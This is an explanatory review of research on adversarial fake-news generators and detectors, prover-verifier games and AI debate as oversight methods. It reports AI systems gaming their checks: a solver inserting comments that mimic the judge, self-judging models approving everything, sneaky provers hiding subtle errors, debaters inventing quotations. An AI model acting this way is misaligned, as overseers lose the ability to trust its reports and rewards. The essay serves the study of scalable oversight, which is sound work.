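### What the rounds added

The test stories come from Chen and colleagues' experiment with a GPT-4o rewriter. *RADAR*'s own generator wrote none of them.

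| How the detector trained | ROC-AUC with retrieval |
|---|---|
| Once, without rounds | 64–71% |
| In rounds, against a fixed generator | 68–71% |
| In rounds, against a generator that adapts | 74–76% |

These figures are from the revised version of the paper. The first version gave 87% for the full system.

Letting the generator adapt therefore made a difference of 3 to 8 percentage points. With about 400 stories of each kind, a score of 75% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points from the choice of stories alone. But *RADAR* achieved its result with three different generators, so luck is a less likely explanation.

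The number of retrieved articles mattered about as much as the kind of training. With one or five articles instead of three, *RADAR*'s scores fell to between 65% and 72%. The researchers chose three because it worked best, apparently on the same test stories, so the 74–76% is probably a little high. The detector scored about 69% on stories altered by GPT-5.3 Instant, a newer model that played no part in the training and got no feedback from the detector.

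Better evidence can add much more than training in rounds. On the final versions of Chen and colleagues' stories, Llama 3.1, with no special training, scored 67% using a news archive and 87% using Google search. Evidence also helped more than feedback in the first version of *RADAR*, where retrieval raised the detector's score by 8 to 12 points, while written feedback and examples of past successes together added less than 3. The later headline score was lower, which makes the exact sizes of these gains doubtful, but the gap between them is wide.

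The detector in the first version had probably learned to recognize habits of machine rewriting. It scored 72% to 75% without any evidence, while five far larger language models scored 49% to 54% without evidence on Chen and colleagues' final stories. The detector was a small classifier and is unlikely to have held more information about the events of March 2024 than GPT-4o did. It may have used length, since the altered stories averaged 53 words and the originals 41.

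In the revised experiments, retrieval added nothing when the retrieved articles barely overlapped with the story. Overlap would often be this low for a local event that only one outlet covered.

A detector can have relevant evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the generator first moved an Iranian election to Saudi Arabia, and the detector rated the story's plausibility at 2 out of 10. By the fifth round, the election was back in Iran and the errors were in smaller details. The detector found from its sources that the date was wrong but still rated the story 9 out of 10.

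### Whether both sides improved

*RADAR* describes the process as co-evolution, but its evidence is mostly about the detector. Training lasted five rounds with one small update per round, so the generator's weights changed in response to only five examples. Any larger change in its behaviour must have come through the feedback and examples in its instructions. The paper uses one dataset and doesn't repeat the training from different random starting points.

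Feedback of this kind can strengthen a generator. After six rounds, Chen and colleagues' rewriter had lowered the detector's ROC-AUC by 6.5 points more when it read explanations from a detector with evidence than when it read explanations from one without. But a stronger generator doesn't automatically produce a stronger detector. Part of *RADAR*'s advantage over a fixed generator may come from training on more varied stories, which a developer could get without training a generator and detector against each other.

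The larger difficulty is that the test stories never changed, so the detector's score doesn't show how well it handled its own generator's stories. A detector could improve from 70% to 75% on Chen and colleagues' stories while its generator went from fooling it a fifth of the time to nearly always, or while the generator got worse. The first version of the paper attributes dips in the detector's score to the generator finding tactics that worked for a while. But with a fixed test, a new tactic couldn't have lowered the score directly. The detector may have adjusted to the latest rewrites and lost some of its ability on other stories, or the dips may be noise.

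### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (SALF) does not change the weights of its generator or detector. The generator takes stories that are already false and rewords them to seem more credible without changing their meaning. In the detector, two teams of language-model agents debate whether the story is true, and another model judges the result. After each debate, a language model lists the weaknesses the debaters found, and further model calls turn the list into better instructions for the generator. The paper calls these steps a "loss" and a "gradient", by analogy with ordinary training, though both consist entirely of text.

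The rewording was very effective against detectors that had no evidence to consult. On Chinese social media posts, DeepSeek V3's F1 score for false stories fell from 0.72 to 0.11. The score of ENDEF, a small model trained for the task, fell from 0.71 to 0.50 on the same posts but hardly changed on English celebrity news. In a test with 100 false and 100 real celebrity stories, people's accuracy fell from 81% to 48% after the rewording. The real stories kept their original wording, so the experiments can't show how many accurate stories a detector would reject if an honest publisher had polished them the same way.

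The detector's improvement is harder to interpret. After one update, it caught 21.7% of the reworded Chinese stories, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% of the English ones, up from 44.9%. Its accuracy and catch rate are identical throughout, which suggests that the test contained only false stories. The update may have made the detector better at recognising falsehoods or just more likely to call any story false. Its instructions change only when it misses a false story, so nothing corrects it for rejecting true ones. The update also gives the debaters the generator's instructions, which few fact-checkers will have for a real opponent.

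SALF's second round gives some evidence of how the generator and detector adapt to each other. On English stories, the original detector missed 55% of the first rewrites, and the updated detector missed 47% of the same rewrites. The generator then revised the stories again, and 59% of the new versions went undetected. The procedure implies that the updated detector judged these, in which case the generator more than made up for the detector's improvement. If the original detector judged them instead, the figure doesn't show how well the updated detector handled the new versions.

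The researchers considered the process close to convergence at that point because the generator's reward had risen by only 0.015. But the reward averages the evasion rate with a score for preserving the story's meaning, and the evasion rate alone had risen by 4 points. Two rounds are also too few to show a cycle.

### Testing every detector against every generator

Researchers can check whether the detector is keeping pace with the generator by saving both after each round and testing every detector against every generator. The table shows two invented contests, with the share of false stories each detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of true ones.

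| | Progress: generator 1 | Progress: generator 2 | Progress: generator 3 | Rotation: generator 1 | Rotation: generator 2 | Rotation: generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 80% | 60% | 45% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Detector 2 | 85% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Detector 3 | 90% | 85% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% |

In both contests, each detector catches 80% of its current opponent's stories, so a developer who recorded only that figure couldn't tell the contests apart. In the first, the top row falls from 80% to 45% as the generator improves, and the figures in each column rise as the detector improves. In the second, both sides are back where they started by the third round. Training against a pool of past opponents should help keep the lower-left figures high.

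Zellers and colleagues' comparison of model sizes was a grid of this kind, and OpenAI built a larger one in 2019. OpenAI trained detectors on GPT-2 text from four sizes of model and three methods of choosing words, then tested each detector on all 12 kinds of text. A detector trained on text from the largest model, with each word chosen from the 40 most likely, scored 99% on that kind of text but about 50%, no better than guessing, on text generated without that limit. Another, trained on text with a more flexible cut-off, scored at least 94% on all 12 kinds. If each detector had been tested only on its own kind of text, the first would have looked better.

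A grid for five rounds would need 25 tests, or 10,000 verdicts with 400 stories in each test. That would take little computation for a small classifier but a lot for a system that debates every story. SALF's detector uses five to seven times as much text per story as its generator. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times and add generators from outside the contest, since two systems can get better at beating each other without getting better at anything else. The true stories should include some that a model has reworded without changing the facts. Otherwise a detector could do well in every cell of the grid by recognising machine rewriting.

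### Whether the false stories are false

Every figure in such a grid depends on the labels. *RADAR* labels a rewrite false because the generator was told to change a fact, but generators sometimes fail to do so. Chen and colleagues used a language model to reject rewrites that didn't contradict the original, and people still found that 29 of the final 431 contained no real error. *The Limitations of Stylometry* had the same problem with a simpler method, adding negations to articles. Among the altered articles that people had taken for genuine, the negation had changed the meaning in only 60%.

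Even a 7% error rate matters, because mislabelled rewrites are more likely than the others to get past the detector. Suppose that 7 of 100 rewrites meant to be false are still true, and that the detector passes 90% of true stories and 20% of false ones. About 6 true and 19 false rewrites will get through, so a quarter of the generator's apparent successes are mislabelled. If the detector improves until it passes only 5% of false stories, more than half are mislabelled. The generator then learns from harmless paraphrases, and the detector is penalised for accepting accurate reports.

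In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the share of failed rewrites stayed at about 7% from the first round to the last, probably because their filter compared every rewrite with the original. *RADAR* uses no such filter and lists the lack of human evaluation among its limitations.

People could use a search engine to check a sample of stories from each round without seeing the labels. They should check the stories that got past the detector especially closely, because mislabelled stories accumulate there. Prover-verifier training avoids most of this work by using problems whose correct answers are already known.

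## Training provers and verifiers on problems with known answers

School mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can compare each final answer with the correct one. In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems to train a prover and a verifier from the GPT-4 family against each other. The prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The researchers wanted to know whether a strong model that learns to satisfy a much weaker verifier will also write solutions that people can check.

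### Rounds of training

The researchers took a standard collection of school word problems, added 100,000 more generated with ChatGPT, and gave half to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same problem. In round 0, the verifier learned from the original prover's solutions, whose mistakes were accidental. The prover then trained against this verifier, writing convincing correct solutions in its helpful role and convincing incorrect ones in its sneaky role.

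Each later round started with fresh copies of both models. The new verifier trained on a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from every earlier round. The amount of training stayed the same, so any improvement between rounds had to come from the mixture.

For a problem $x$, the verifier gives a solution $z$ a score $V(x,z)$, which can be any number. Training compares a correct solution $z^+$ with an incorrect one $z^-$ and minimises the average of

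$$-\ln \sigma\big(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-)\big) + \lambda V(x,z)^2, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The first term is about 0.13 if the correct solution scores two points higher than the incorrect one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. This term depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 1,000 to both would not change it. The second term, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, prevents such shifts by keeping scores near zero.

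The prover writes a batch of solutions to a problem in one role. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the batch average. A correct answer suits the helpful role and a wrong answer suits the sneaky role. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

An invented batch of four solutions shows how this works.

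| Solution | $V'$ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover is penalized more for the correct solution that scored below average than for the wrong one that scored above average. This violates an assumption of the researchers' Theorem 1, that a helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one. The researchers put convincingness first because it worked better in practice.

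### Stronger verifiers and subtler errors

In each round, the sneaky prover eventually found wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the researchers then ended the round. The sneaky prover needed more training steps to find such solutions in later rounds. But both roles shared one set of weights, so training for one may have interfered with the other. This may also be why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round.

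To remove this complication, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against the verifiers from five rounds. They used three rewards, one of which was just the verifier's score, the reward a persuader would have. All three kinds of attacker generally needed more steps to beat later verifiers. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution when half of the candidates were correct.

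The sneaky prover's errors became harder to find. In an early example about the length of three exams, it added 45 and 90 to get 110, then multiplied 3 by 60 to get 150. In a later one, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The prover set up the division correctly but got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its solution called for four gallons instead of three and a cost of \$100 per flatmate instead of \$75. The other steps followed logically. When GPT-4 graded small portions of such solutions, the worst portion stayed clearly flawed from round to round, while the average portion became sounder. Chen and colleagues' news rewriter also moved its errors into smaller details.

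A related experiment assigned the prover no role and rewarded it only for the verifier's score. The researchers trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, added its solutions to the verifier's training data, and started again. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds. The verifiers sometimes became more resistant to attackers trained with the other rewards, but not always. Repeated retraining can therefore make a verifier harder to fool, even for a prover rewarded only for convincing it, as long as someone labels the prover's solutions correctly.

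### What people could check

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose a lot, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. According to OpenAI's project summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

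In the main human study, 75 judges had 45 seconds to check each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, to problems such as finding the combined weight of five animals and their container. Over 15,983 judgements, people checked the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately than those from earlier rounds. Each judge saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the prover, so the improvement wasn't due to later versions making fewer mistakes. By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions only about as well as the original prover's, though training had made the prover itself more accurate.

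The known answers cover only the final number, but the judges had to assess the whole solution. A judge who rejected faulty reasoning that reached the right number would apparently have counted as wrong.

The evidence that people got worse at checking *sneaky* solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot study with ten judges and a one-minute limit, which the researchers call potentially flawed. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have made them better at checking later solutions, but fatigue could explain the decline. The same pilot found no significant change for the prover trained without roles, which counts slightly against fatigue, though that comparison covered only three rounds.

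### How much weaker the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, measured by the computing power spent on their initial training.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, inaccurate provers and solutions that were hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 | More robust over time, but two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 |
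| 1/100 | No tested attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
| Equal | No gain in robustness over the rounds; accurate provers whose solutions were hard to follow |

Provers trained against the smallest verifier wrote strange solutions. In one, for a problem about a father's age, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts", then gave the answer in dollars. The researchers suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check the solutions at all, in which case training rewards the prover for whatever raises the verifier's score.

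Their explanation for the equal-sized verifier is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness across 37 models that had no adversarial training. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checking was less useful when the solver and verifier gave more similar answers.

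This suggests that similarity may matter more than size. All the models in the OpenAI experiment came from one family, so a verifier closer to the prover in size was probably also closer in other ways. Testing equal-sized verifiers from different families would help separate the effects of size and similarity, but the researchers didn't do this.

They also warn that poor tuning may explain the failures at both extremes, because they adjusted the mixture of old and new solutions for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and then used the same mixture for the other sizes. The success at one hundredth is not conclusive either, since an attacker might have succeeded with more than 8,000 steps or a method nobody tried.

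A verifier doesn't need to match a persuader's general ability to improve against it. In this experiment, verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute all produced similar training dynamics. But each new round of training gave them correct labels for the prover's latest attempts to mislead them, and a public fact-checker often lacks such labels.

### Learning the style instead of the mathematics

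One alternative reward put correctness first. The prover received the verifier's score if its answer suited its role, and otherwise a fixed penalty of −2, which was lower than almost any score. This reward fits the assumptions of Theorem 1 better than the main reward does, but it worked worse. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, and the number did not begin to rise until round 5.

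The likely reason is a shortcut in the verifier's training data. Suppose 90% of helpful solutions are correct and 95% of sneaky ones are wrong. If the two roles write in noticeably different styles, a verifier that recognises the role from the style will judge 92.5% of an equal mix of the two correctly without checking any arithmetic. The next sneaky prover can then succeed by copying the helpful style.

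To test this explanation, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. With the main reward, its ROC-AUC was close to 100% at the end of the first round but stayed near 50%, or chance, throughout the last. By then the small model could barely distinguish the two roles' solutions, which suggests that the verifier had fewer superficial clues. With the reward that put correctness first, the roles remained easy to tell apart.

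The difference probably comes from what the sneaky prover learns first under each reward. Under the alternative reward, it can escape the fixed penalty by giving any wrong answer, however implausible, but under the main reward it always loses one point for a solution that scores below average, so it has to stay convincing while it learns to be wrong. A developer training a fact-checker could run the same test by checking whether a small model can tell true claims from false ones without evidence. If the small model can, the fact-checker may be learning the same clues.

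### The accuracy cost of checkable solutions

Training the prover to write for a weak verifier made it less accurate than training it only for correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI says the checkable prover achieved about half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

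The prover in the OpenAI experiment had to solve each problem and explain its solution in the same text. A mathematician can do rough work before writing a short proof, but this prover had no separate space for it. Kirchner and colleagues recognised that this might have inflated the legibility tax and proposed using one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze its weights. They trained a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's rough work into a solution that a smaller verifier would accept. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, while in its sneaky role it was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator were copies of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5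 billion.

On 1,024 new problems, the accuracies were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This follows almost directly from the design, because copying an answer is easy. Kim and Lee didn't run a test with people to answer the harder question of whether the translations are easier to check. In the two rounds they plot, the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the second verifier than the first, which suggests that the verifier improved.

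An example in the paper gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 126, then gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translator showed the same two steps but answered 126. The faithful solution had become shorter by leaving out the addition, which was the only step that separated it from the false one.

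The 35-point gap between the two kinds of training probably overstates the benefit of separation. In the ordinary game, a modified version of OpenAI's, the single prover wrote its final solution without any rough work. Kim and Lee say this may have been another main cause of the game's low accuracy. A fairer comparison would let the single prover think first and show the verifier only the final explanation.

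Separating the solver from the translator also creates a risk. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the faithful translator must present a false answer as correct. The training reward partly allows for this, because wrong answers that score above average receive less reward the higher they score. When the system is in use, though, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so it still depends on the verifier to detect them.

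### When one model plays both sides

Running separate provers and verifiers is expensive, so some developers train one model to do both jobs. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to write programs and then score pairs of them from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly correct). Tests showed which programs worked. Training increased a weighted sum of two rewards, one for writing working programs and one for scoring programs accurately.

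Without safeguards, the model could drift into writing empty or trivially wrong programs. These received no reward as programs but were very easy to judge, and the model received the full verification reward for giving both programs in such a pair a score of 0. It therefore appeared to be an excellent verifier, although neither its programs nor its judgements were useful.

The reward for writing programs can't easily reverse this. If every program for a problem fails, they all earn zero and training gets no signal. This happened when Arunkumar and colleagues used a verifier that ignored the model's reasons. Singh and colleagues prevented the collapse by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one working program.

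In another failure, the model learned to give every program a score of 0.5. The reward fell in proportion to the verifier's error, so this score always received half of the maximum, whether or not the program worked. The researchers fixed this by giving no reward for any score more than 0.2 away from the truth. The model then had to give scores near 0 or 1 to be rewarded. With both fixes, it wrote working programs 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than a model trained only to write them.

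Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft-SVeRL* that a model can also inflate its score by approving everything. They trained a model to follow instructions such as length limits, and the same model judged whether it had complied. Its measured reward rose, but its true success rate on a standard test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Unlike a separate, frozen verifier, one that shares the prover's weights can become more lenient during training, which raises the reward just as well as improving the answers does.

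Using a frozen copy of the original model as the verifier stopped the decline but did not improve the success rate, which was 73.8% after 200 steps. OpenAI's equal-sized verifier had similarly disappointing results. With labelled examples and a penalty for approving failed answers, the self-judging model reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Larger external verifiers led to success rates of 84% to 85% after 500 steps, though the extra training may explain part of the difference.

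The OpenAI game prevents these strategies. A helpful solution earns a positive reward only if its answer is correct, and the verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so it can't do well by approving or rejecting everything. Both protections require someone to know the correct answers.

### How much ground truth is enough

A developer may be able to check only some answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments that alternated between a faulty verifier and an exact one. Using the exact verifier in every tenth step mostly solved the problem when the faulty one alone would have made progress level off. When the faulty one alone would have made performance collapse, this only delayed the collapse slightly, but using the exact verifier in every second step prevented it. How many answers the developer needs to check therefore depends on how badly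 the faulty verifier fails, which the developer may not know beforehand.

Some methods use agreement between answers in place of correct labels. A model answers a mathematics problem many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose the model gives ten wrong answers, of which four are the same number and the other six are all different. Training then rewards the four and correctly withholds the reward from the six. As the model's answers become more consistent, all ten may converge on the same wrong number, and training will then reward all of them.

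Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. In one model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during training. They then taught the same model to also verify answers, using the most common answers as examples of correct work and the rarest as examples of mistakes. Training skipped a problem if most of the model's verifications rejected the most common answer. The share of correct rewards then stayed above 90%, and the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%.

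The verifier could learn from these imperfect labels because most were right from the start and the errors weren't consistent enough to teach it something false. We can't assume the same of labels for contested factual claims. If most of the text a model was trained on repeats a myth, its answers will tend to agree on the myth, and a verifier trained on that agreement will learn to judge the myth true.

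Fewer expert labels are needed when an alleged mistake is easier to check than to find. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on mathematical proofs that experts had scored. At first, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check whether the faults it reported were real. In the last two rounds of training, these models labelled new proofs without human help. They examined each proof many times, gave it a low score if several reports of a serious fault held up, and treated it as correct if none did. In sample checks, their labels agreed well with expert judgement. Experts found that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

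Researchers can also use known final answers to label the steps that lead to them. In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky model altered one step of a correct solution, and another model completed the solution several times from both the original and the altered step. The researchers kept the pair only if the original step led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. They could then train a critic on these subtle errors without asking people to label each step.

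### Contested claims

These methods transfer only partly to fact-checking. If a verifier reports that a field guide gives 30 days for the plover's eggs instead of 50, somebody can open the guide and check. But failing to find a fault is weaker evidence that a factual claim is true than that a proof is correct. A proof contains all of its reasoning, so any gap is in the proof itself, while the only evidence against a false claim may be in an archive that nobody searched. Lu and colleagues found that verification consistently brought larger gains on mathematical and logical problems than on other tasks, including factual recall.

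Wrong labels are also especially harmful in a game with a sneaky prover. Suppose an official crime figure is wrong, so the training data labels a claim that gives the correct figure as false. The game then rewards the helpful prover for arguing against the truth and the sneaky prover for defending it. The better the sneaky prover's evidence, the more the verifier learns to distrust evidence of that kind. Correct labels elsewhere might outweigh scattered errors. But if the labels consistently follow one institution's view, the verifier will learn to agree with that institution, and it will still score very well on a test labeled the same way.

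Kirchner and colleagues expected their method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hoped that training on varied subjects with known answers would carry over to others, but they had only one collection of problems, so they couldn't test this. A developer could try it with old disputes that later evidence settled, such as whether a reported chemical leak had happened. The verifier would see only the evidence available at the time, and the developer would compare its verdicts with what investigators eventually established. The developer would also need to check that the underlying language model hadn't already learned the outcome.

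Even this would cover only settled disputes, which are probably easier than open ones. If experts disagree because the evidence is incomplete, a verifier that must answer "true" or "false" will be trained to express more confidence than the evidence supports. The correct label would often be "not enough evidence", and the sneaky prover's task would then include making an open question look settled.

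## Letting a second AI argue the other side

Prover-verifier training needs someone who knows the correct answers. Debate is meant for questions whose answers the verifier's developer doesn't know. The verifier, which researchers call the judge, receives arguments from two persuaders instead of one. Only one persuader can win, so each is rewarded for exposing the other's errors. The judge sees objections it might never have found alone, even though it is no more capable than before.

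### Why a lie should lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Both may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either system to lie.

The central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That depends on several premises:

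1. A false answer has a flaw that a debater can show in a few steps, each simple enough for the judge to check.
2. The opponent can find the flaw, which requires two debaters of roughly equal ability.
3. The judge accepts the refutation, even after starting out believing the lie.

If all three hold, liars lose to honest opponents. Training that rewards winning should then make both debaters honest, provided it gets close to the best strategies. Irving and colleagues worry that honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, which would let lying return. They also think the central claim needs to be tested by experiment.

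The opponent's reply is what extends the judge's reach. Let $H(q,x,y)=1$ if the judge sides with the first debater on question $q$ after reading that debater's statement $x$ and the opponent's reply $y$. With perfect play, the first debater wins if

$$\exists x\;\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

meaning that some statement survives every possible reply. The judge doesn't have to consider all the replies, because the opponent has already looked for the most damaging one.

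### Lies that are easy and hard to refute

Suppose one AI falsely claims that the Malaysian plover incubates its eggs for 50 days. Its opponent can refute this briefly by quoting a field guide that gives 30 days. The first AI can call that figure a misprint, but the opponent can then quote a second guide. This works only if the judge can trust the quotations. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

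A long argument can also be easy to refute if its error is in one place. Suppose a report adds up plover counts from 1,024 sites, and one count is invented. The report's defender gives a subtotal for each half of the sites, and the opponent says which half is wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After ten steps, they disagree about a single site, and the judge can look up its record. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

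Suppose instead that every count is 5% too high, which is within the usual margin of error for counting birds. The total is then high enough to make a stable population look like it's growing, but at any single site the opponent can only point to an error that the judge would excuse. To win, the opponent has to argue that so many errors in the same direction can't be chance, and the judge has to follow the statistical argument. This makes the first premise doubtful, and Irving and colleagues list the need to weigh many pieces of evidence among their reasons to worry.

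The second premise can also fail, because a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, if a very large number is the product of two large primes, a fast test can show that it isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can say that the number is prime, divide the candidates for its smaller factor into ten groups, and claim for each group that it doesn't contain a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments.

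### Putting probabilities on the steps

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), makes debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, which gives up the advantage of short debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep debates short by giving the opponent an easier job. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose estimate it considers too high or too low, and says which. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover's reward is larger the further the estimate was off in the direction it named.

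In the example with the large number, the estimator gives the original claim a low probability and each of the ten statements a probability of 90%. The prover can't identify the false statement either, so it will usually pick a true one, and the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error again in the next step, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the error.

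Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, match any dishonest prover. An honest prover wins only if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't cause a large error in the conclusion. The method therefore rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. A proof in which all 100 steps must be right is much less stable, since a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion almost certainly wrong.

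The work is theoretical, and its guarantee can require a lot of computation. If the prover splits each claim into $q$ parts, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion when $q$ is ten. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

### What the first experiments found

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw their arguments but not the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

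| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making a single adviser more persuasive made the judge less accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped more when the adviser was defending the wrong answer. In debates, the judge became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, because the honest debater benefited more than the dishonest one. When people still chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had picked weak quotations.

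Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. Their models had also been trained to be honest, which may have made the dishonest debaters less effective.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and logic. Debate again beat a single adviser. It clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a judge who could read the article did better still without a debate. On text questions where everyone had the same information, GPT-3.5 as judge gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 didn't gain significantly, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters.

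In another version, the debater or adviser chose which answer to defend, as a persuader normally would. When it had an opponent, judges were much more likely to notice that it had chosen a wrong answer, but also somewhat less likely to believe it when it was right.

These models are now old, but newer work supports a similar explanation for the mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debates about code and logic helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

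### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker, fixed judge model. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

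The researchers then also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic, also a persuader, exploited the judge too. It won almost every debate by writing long critiques until the researchers limited it to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tested versions of each side against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both sides improved at first, and there was no clear cycling, though comparing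 only nearby versions might miss a slow cycle. It is unknown whether the method works for claims that have no checkable answer.

### Claims that people already have opinions about

Judges of factual claims often have an opinion before the debate starts, which casts doubt on the third premise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with one copy that defended a randomly chosen side. The models could cite relevant sources.

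Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, and both groups gained 7 points. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61% to 60%. When an adviser argued against a judge who had been right, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. People with mainstream beliefs switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

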